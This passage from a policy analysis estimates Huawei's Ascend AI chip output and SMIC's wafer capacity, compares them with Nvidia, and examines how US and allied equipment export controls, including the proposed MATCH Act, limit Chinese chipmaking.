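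Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies, because TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. McGuire also saw the drop in performance as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026) argues that combining smaller dies with advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes.

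The advantage depends on N+3 having about as few defects as N+2. If N+3 has twice as many, the 950's yield falls to about 12%, and 10,000 wafers a month would produce only 0.8 million chips a year. Those chips would provide less total computing power than the 910C does on N+2. But dies as large as the 910C's would have a yield of only about 3% on such a process.

### How many Ascends did Huawei make?

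Estimates of Huawei's Ascend chip supply in 2025 differ more than threefold. Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce for industry and security, told a congressional hearing in June that Huawei's production capacity for the year would be "at or below 200,000" chips (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025; quoted in Combs, *China's AI and semiconductor sector showing strong growth despite US export controls*). Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs, according to Tsai and Li, and Mizuho expected shipments of 700,000 Ascends of all types.

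The highest figures are from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Huawei's shipments were 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is almost the same, at 800,000, but it draws on SemiAnalysis's memory data, so it may not be independent confirmation. McGuire attributes a much lower 2025 figure to SemiAnalysis, 200,000 to 300,000 chips, which is closer to SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 if Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM.

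Even an exact count of shipments wouldn't show how many dies SMIC made, because Huawei also used shell companies to have TSMC make Ascend dies, in violation of US export controls. CSIS's government sources put the number of TSMC-made dies at more than 2 million, and Patel and colleagues put it at more than 2.9 million. If every Ascend shipped in 2024 was a single-die 910B, SemiAnalysis's figures imply that the chips shipped over the two years contained about 2 million dies. If a quarter of the packages failed, Huawei would have needed about 2.6 million dies, all of which could have come from the TSMC stockpile if those dies worked.

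SemiAnalysis counts dies from both SMIC and TSMC in the Ascend shipments, and expected the stockpile of TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026. But a teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC dies in the 910C, and McGuire says TSMC may have made the vast majority of 910B and 910C dies, or even all of them.

SMIC could also have made more dies than Huawei shipped. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected it to make enough in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though they thought a memory shortage would leave some of the dies unused. Because each 910C uses two dies, that is about 2.5 million working dies. At a 20% yield, SMIC would have to process 13,000 wafers a month all year to make them, most of the 15,000 a month that TD Cowen believed Huawei had bought for all its chips. To meet SemiAnalysis's forecast, SMIC would therefore need either a better yield or a rapid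 expansion of capacity during the year.

Kessler's estimate could be compatible with 800,000 shipments if it counted only chips with SMIC dies. In the worked example, 200,000 910Cs would take only about 3,000 wafers a month. It is unclear from Kessler's quoted remark which chips were counted, and SemiAnalysis called the figure "significantly off the mark".

For 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, the same number that the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship. Epoch AI built its estimate from the available memory:

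- 750,000 are 950PRs, a version of the 950 that probably uses cheaper, slower memory in place of HBM.
- 430,000 are 910Cs with HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.
- 240,000 are 950DTs with Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 are 950DTs with smuggled HBM, a number Epoch AI calls highly speculative.

### Memory or wafers?

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI think HBM limits Ascend production. Patel and colleagues calculated that China had acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 more. They estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs that year with unlimited HBM. But even if SMIC reached 60,000 advanced wafers a month and gave all of them to Ascend, leaving none for phones, making that many would require a yield of about 23%.

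Other sources emphasise manufacturing. In 2025, the investment research firm Bernstein wrote in *中国AI芯片大报告* that the main bottlenecks were "probably both foundry capacity" and advanced packaging, which joins logic dies to HBM. In June 2026, the Financial Times' *Huawei’s big comeback tests limits of US chip controls* described manufacturing as the remaining bottleneck, with demand outstripping supply even as SMIC expanded and Huawei prepared to open its own lines. Liang and Li's July warning about SMIC's capacity doesn't show whether manufacturing or HBM is the tighter limit, because they compared capacity with chip design, not with HBM. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists logic, HBM and packaging as severely constrained.

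Epoch AI assumes that HBM is the limit through 2028, without deriving this from a model of SMIC's output, and acknowledges that its figures would be upper bounds if logic or packaging ran short first. As a rough test using the worked example, Epoch AI's 1.07 million 950s would need about 4,700 wafers a month, and its 430,000 910Cs another 6,700 if SMIC made all the dies. Adding 30 million phone chips a year, at 450 dies per wafer and a 70% yield, would bring the total to about 19,000. That is below the range of 30,000 to 60,000 wafers a month for SMIC's installed capacity in late 2026, so HBM is the more likely limit for Huawei. But if N+3 has twice the defects of N+2, the AI chips alone would need about 20,000 wafers a month, and capacity at the lower end of the range would start to look tight.

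Smaller designers could still run short of wafers. Cambricon alone planned to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, up from about 142,000 in 2025, according to TechRadar.

Wafer supply would again limit Huawei's Ascend production if its memory supply grew faster than its supply of working dies. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026. Smuggled HBM, wider use of slower memory, or less memory per unit of computing power could make this happen sooner.

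Future Ascend chips will also need more silicon. Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 and again with the 970 in 2028, while Epoch AI expects SMIC's transistor density to rise by only about 20%. If performance rose in proportion to the number of transistors, a 970 would need about 3.3 times the logic area of a 950. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027. The extra demand for wafers may therefore come sooner than Epoch AI assumed.

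Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that the switch would come between 2028 and 2030. Its 2028 estimate for Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, is just under 1 million H100-equivalents, which would take about 9,000 wafers a month in the worked example. Its optimistic scenario for 2030 includes enough Chinese HBM for 12 to 18 million. At the 950's yield and performance per unit of area, that would take 105,000 to 157,000 wafers a month, more than the 80,000 that SemiAnalysis forecasts for SMIC's entire advanced capacity in 2027. Doubling the yield to 70% would halve the number of wafers needed.

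### How this compares with Nvidia

Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 into 0.88 million H100-equivalents, and the 5.9 million chips it expects Nvidia to produce into 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. The conversion probably overstates Huawei's relative computing power, because it ignores software and other differences in real use. On paper, a 910C has about 80% of an H100's computing power, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly found that it delivered about 60% of an H100's performance when running AI models, according to CSIS.

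McGuire assumed much higher production than most public estimates and still reached a similar result. If Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, its total computing power would be about 5%, 4% and 2% of Nvidia's in those years. The share falls because Nvidia's chips improve faster and Nvidia's volume also grows.

More wafers would narrow the gap with Nvidia but not close it. If SMIC made 60,000 advanced wafers a month, used them all for Ascend 950s at the yield in the worked example, and had unlimited memory, it could produce about 6.9 million H100-equivalents a year. That is 30% of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia in 2026, and Huawei would get no new phone processors from SMIC.

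## How far do equipment controls limit SMIC's expansion?

So far, the controls have held back SMIC's technology and yields more than the number of wafers it can process. They keep EUV machines out of China, but SMIC bought many DUV scanners before the rules covered them, and American tools reached its main 7nm plant through other Chinese companies. A US bill close to passing in December 2026 would go further by restricting sales of DUV immersion machines and repairs to the ones China already has.

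### The rules so far

SMIC came close to getting EUV machines. Industry sources told CSIS that ASML was ready to ship them to China in early 2020, and that SMIC planned to develop its EUV process with European laboratories such as IMEC, a Belgian research centre. The Dutch government, under American pressure, did not allow the shipment.

In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American technology. The department said it would normally refuse licences for equipment needed only for chips at 10nm and below. Many chipmaking tools also work for older chips, so SMIC could still buy much of the equipment used on a 7nm line.

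The US rules of October 2022 were much broader. Suppliers needed a licence to send American equipment to any Chinese plant making logic chips at about 14nm or below, and Americans needed one to support such a plant. Updates in October 2023 and December 2024 added more types of tools and more Chinese companies. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In September 2023 the Netherlands did the same for ASML's newer immersion scanners, from the NXT:2000i onwards.

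ASML's older immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, have needed a Dutch export licence since September 2024, but China can still get them. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that NXT:1980 machines could go to Chinese chipmakers, including certain SMIC sites, because the rules depend on whether a plant makes advanced chips. They judged the scanners fully capable of 7nm-class production, and probably of finer processes if the chipmaker accepted slower output and lower yields. Dry DUV scanners, which print the coarser layers without a film of water, fall outside these licence requirements.

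### How many wafers a scanner allows

The number of wafers that a stock of scanners can support is:

wafers per month = scanners × exposures per hour × working hours per month ÷ exposures per wafer

ASML rates the NXT:1980Di, a version of the older model, at 275 wafers an hour. If each scanner works productively for 504 hours, or 70% of a 30-day month, ten can make about 1.39 million exposures in that month. SMIC doesn't publish how many immersion exposures each process needs, so the counts in the table are assumptions. The count for N+2 is about half of the 60-plus lithography layers that SemiAnalysis reported in 2023, since cheaper dry scanners can print the rest.

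| Process | Immersion exposures per wafer (assumed) | Wafers per month from ten scanners |
|---|---|---|
| 14nm | 12 | 115,500 |
| N+2 | 30 | 46,200 |
| N+3 | 40 | 34,700 |

Under these assumptions, moving ten scanners from 14nm chips to N+2 cuts their output by 60%, and moving them from N+2 to N+3 cuts it by another quarter. Multipatterning takes more scanner time per wafer, so output falls even if SMIC has the same number of scanners.

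The best available figure for SMIC's scanner stock comes from industry sources, who told CSIS in December 2024 that SMIC had enough ASML immersion scanners for 85,000 wafers a month across SN1, its 14nm plant, and SN2, its plant for 7nm and 5nm-class chips. SMIC reportedly got them before the Dutch controls took effect. If it splits production evenly between the plants, as it had said it would, and SN2 makes only N+2, then by the same arithmetic the 85,000 wafers need about 1.8 million exposures a month, or 13 scanners. With those scanners, SMIC could make about 60,000 wafers a month of N+2 alone, or 45,000 of N+3 alone.

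That conversion depends only on the exposure counts, because the scanners' speed and working hours cancel out. If 14nm chips need 20 exposures instead of 12, the N+2 figure rises to about 71,000. The 85,000 is exactly the maximum capacity SMIC had announced for the two plants. The sources may have meant that SMIC had enough scanners to fill both plants, in which case it could own more.

The scanners SMIC had in 2024 could support roughly the 60,000 advanced wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2026, if all of them were N+2 and SMIC made no 14nm wafers. Reaching SemiAnalysis's 2027 forecast of 80,000 would take about five more scanners if all the wafers were N+2, or about ten more if they were all N+3. Those are small numbers, and SMIC could have bought NXT:1980 scanners since 2024.

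### Why etching and deposition ran short first

CSIS found that the bottleneck in SMIC's expansion of 7nm production in 2024 was access to American equipment for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement, not lithography scanners.

Multipatterning worsens shortages of deposition and etching machines, because the extra rounds of spacers create more work for those machines than for scanners. A plant with plenty of scanners can therefore still have too few deposition and etching machines to make use of them.

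SMIC made up at least part of the shortage by taking over tools from other Chinese companies. Some US rules applied to all of China, but others only to particular buyers or uses, so a supplier could legally sell a machine to one Chinese fab and not to another. According to CSIS's sources, the chipmakers SiEn and Pensun told American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14nm, and denied any connection with Huawei. Government officials told CSIS that suppliers often needed no licence in such cases.

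SiEn and Pensun negotiated a sale of chipmaking tools to SMIC in late 2024 and completed it in early 2025. They had stocked up ahead of the controls, following what one source described as a principle of "buy everything you can, while you can". They had too few customers to use everything they bought, and some of the machines had never run in production. Huawei's fab in Dongguan also supplied tools to SMIC. Moving such tools to a restricted plant requires a new licence, but CSIS points out that SMIC's 7nm production with American equipment was already illegal.

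CSIS concluded that the transfer removed SMIC's near-term equipment bottleneck and that the size of the SN2 building would be the next limit. It based this on unnamed sources, who believed that SMIC had all the tools it wanted either installed or waiting on site. Even if they were right, SMIC can't easily repeat the transfer, because it relied on idle machines bought under looser rules.

### Buying ahead of the allies

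Patel and colleagues describe a second way around the controls, which is to buy equipment from US allies while their rules lag behind Washington's. When Washington adds new equipment controls, it routinely exempts Dutch and Japanese companies on the grounds that their governments have their own export rules. Those governments often adopt similar controls six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese chipmakers place rush orders for years' worth of equipment, and Japanese suppliers charge extra for fast delivery. Many important suppliers were getting well over 40% of their revenue from China.

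The Netherlands and Japan also had no matching rules on re-exports, so a restricted tool could reach China through a third country. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Most of that equipment was for fabs that SemiAnalysis believes Huawei controls, not for SMIC, but the Dongguan transfer shows that tools can move between them.

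SMIC's addition of about 8,000 to 9,000 12-inch wafers of monthly capacity each quarter in 2026 suggests that it can still equip new lines. But much of that capacity could be for older chips, for which SMIC can still legally buy most tools.

### Repairs and spare parts

Stockpiled scanners still need maintenance because parts wear out, lasers lose power and alignment drifts. ASML's engineers know how to fix the machines. According to Faisal (2026) in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, servicing covers repairs, software updates and training.

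Cutting off this support would reduce the working hours in the scanner formula. If SMIC's scanners did productive work for 50% of the month instead of 70%, the scanners' capacity would fall by 29%, from about 60,000 N+2 wafers a month to about 42,500. Poorer alignment would also lower yields, probably first on N+3, which has very little room for error.

The drop would take time. Americans have needed a licence to support China's advanced plants since October 2022, but SMIC has still managed to bring N+3 into production. It could keep its scanners running for a while with stockpiled parts, spares stripped from other machines and its own technicians. Nobody has published an estimate of how long they would last this way.

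In JPMorgan's worst case, new restrictions would eliminate up to half of ASML's revenue from servicing immersion DUV machines already in use (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). This implies that a very large part of the world's immersion scanner maintenance takes place in China. The estimate covers all of China's chipmakers, including those that make memory and older chips, so it is weak evidence of how much SMIC itself depends on ASML's engineers.

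### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allied governments, including the Dutch and Japanese, 150 days to align their rules on selling and repairing advanced chipmaking machines in China with American rules. After that, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to equipment from any ally that had not done so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill would cover more DUV machines than the Dutch rules do.

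In July, lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the additions on December 3. His was the last approval the measures needed, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of December 4, the MATCH Act was not yet law.

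Negotiators also seem to have weakened the servicing ban. Faisal reports that an earlier version would have prohibited ASML and others from servicing restricted tools in China, while the current one would require them to get US permission. If that wording survives, the effect on SMIC would depend on how many licences the Commerce Department granted, and could range from a gradual shutdown of its scanners to little change.

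The Dutch government has opposed the bill instead of offering to match it. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing in November that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in Chinese state media. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, also objected. The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress arguing that the US risked undermining the technological lead it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). By December 4 Jetten had also announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

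### Would it cap SMIC's capacity?

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in April that without these tools China "can't make their own chips" and probably wouldn't be able to for years, as quoted by People's Daily Online. A weaker version of this claim is plausible for advanced chips. SMIC has no proven replacement for ASML's immersion scanners, so a complete ban on sales would limit it to the scanners it already has, and each move to a finer process would then reduce the number of wafers it could make. In the worked example, a ban would start to limit output somewhere between 45,000 and 60,000 advanced wafers a month, plus whatever the scanners SMIC has bought since 2024 can add. That is well short of the national target of 100,000, though other Chinese fabs also have scanners.

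A sales ban without a servicing ban would not affect existing production, and buyers would have months of warning. If the defence bill became law at the end of December 2026, the 150 days would run until about the end of May 2027, which is nearly as long as the six-month lag that SemiAnalysis criticised. Buyers can stockpile a lot in less time. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of HBM in the month between the announcement and enforcement of US memory controls in December 2024. Scanners take much longer to build than memory, so the number SMIC could stockpile would depend on how many ASML had ready or would divert from other customers.

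ASML's sales don't yet suggest a rush of that kind. China made up nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to a Politico figure cited in Stanciuc, and the company expects about 20% for 2026, according to the Global Times article *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). But strong demand for AI chips has increased ASML's sales elsewhere, so China's share could fall without much change in the number of machines it buys.

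ASML and the Dutch government have good financial reason to resist. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. JPMorgan's main estimate is lower, at about 10% of ASML's projected revenue. If China would otherwise provide about 20%, this estimate implies that ASML would keep around half of its Chinese business. China could also retaliate. In April its State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial, according to People's Daily Online.

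ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines, as Zhang reports. Dassen has a commercial interest in saying so, but a ban could make Chinese chipmakers more willing to use domestic scanners. A Chinese scanner maker needs fabs that will tolerate a worse machine while it fixes the problems, and fabs have little reason to do that while they can buy from ASML. But China was already spending heavily on its own tools before anyone proposed the bill. The loss of ASML's machines would also hurt chipmakers immediately, while domestic replacements would arrive later and might not work.

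### Chinese-made machines

China is furthest along in making the kinds of tools that held SMIC back in 2024. The Chinese equipment makers AMEC and Naura already sell etching and deposition machines to fabs in production. Huawei has set up its own tool company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign equipment. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that SiCarrier had recently raised $2.8 billion. Inspection and measurement tools are harder to replace, which affects yield more than the number of wafers SMIC can process.

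Chinese-made immersion scanners were at the testing stage in late 2025. The Financial Times reported that September that SMIC was testing a DUV immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company linked to SiCarrier. The scanner was designed for 28nm chips, so SMIC would need multipatterning to make 7nm chips with it. Such a trial can show that a scanner prints usable patterns, but a production machine must also align dozens of layers accurately on thousands of wafers a day and rarely break down.

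Even a mediocre domestic scanner could still help. In the worked example, one ASML machine supports about 4,600 N+2 wafers a month. A Chinese one that ran at a third of the speed would support about 1,500 if its alignment was good enough. SMIC could also use it for the less demanding layers and save the ASML scanners for the most demanding ones. A working Chinese DUV scanner therefore matters more than an EUV one for how many wafers SMIC can make in the next few years.

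A Chinese EUV machine is further off. In early 2025 CSIS saw no credible near-term way for China to get the technology, although Huawei was working on it at research sites in Shanghai and Shenzhen. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with its EUV machines did not go on sale until 2019. China may need much less time because it knows the design works and employs former ASML engineers. But in 2026 Huawei's He Tingbo still described EUV as out of the company's reach.
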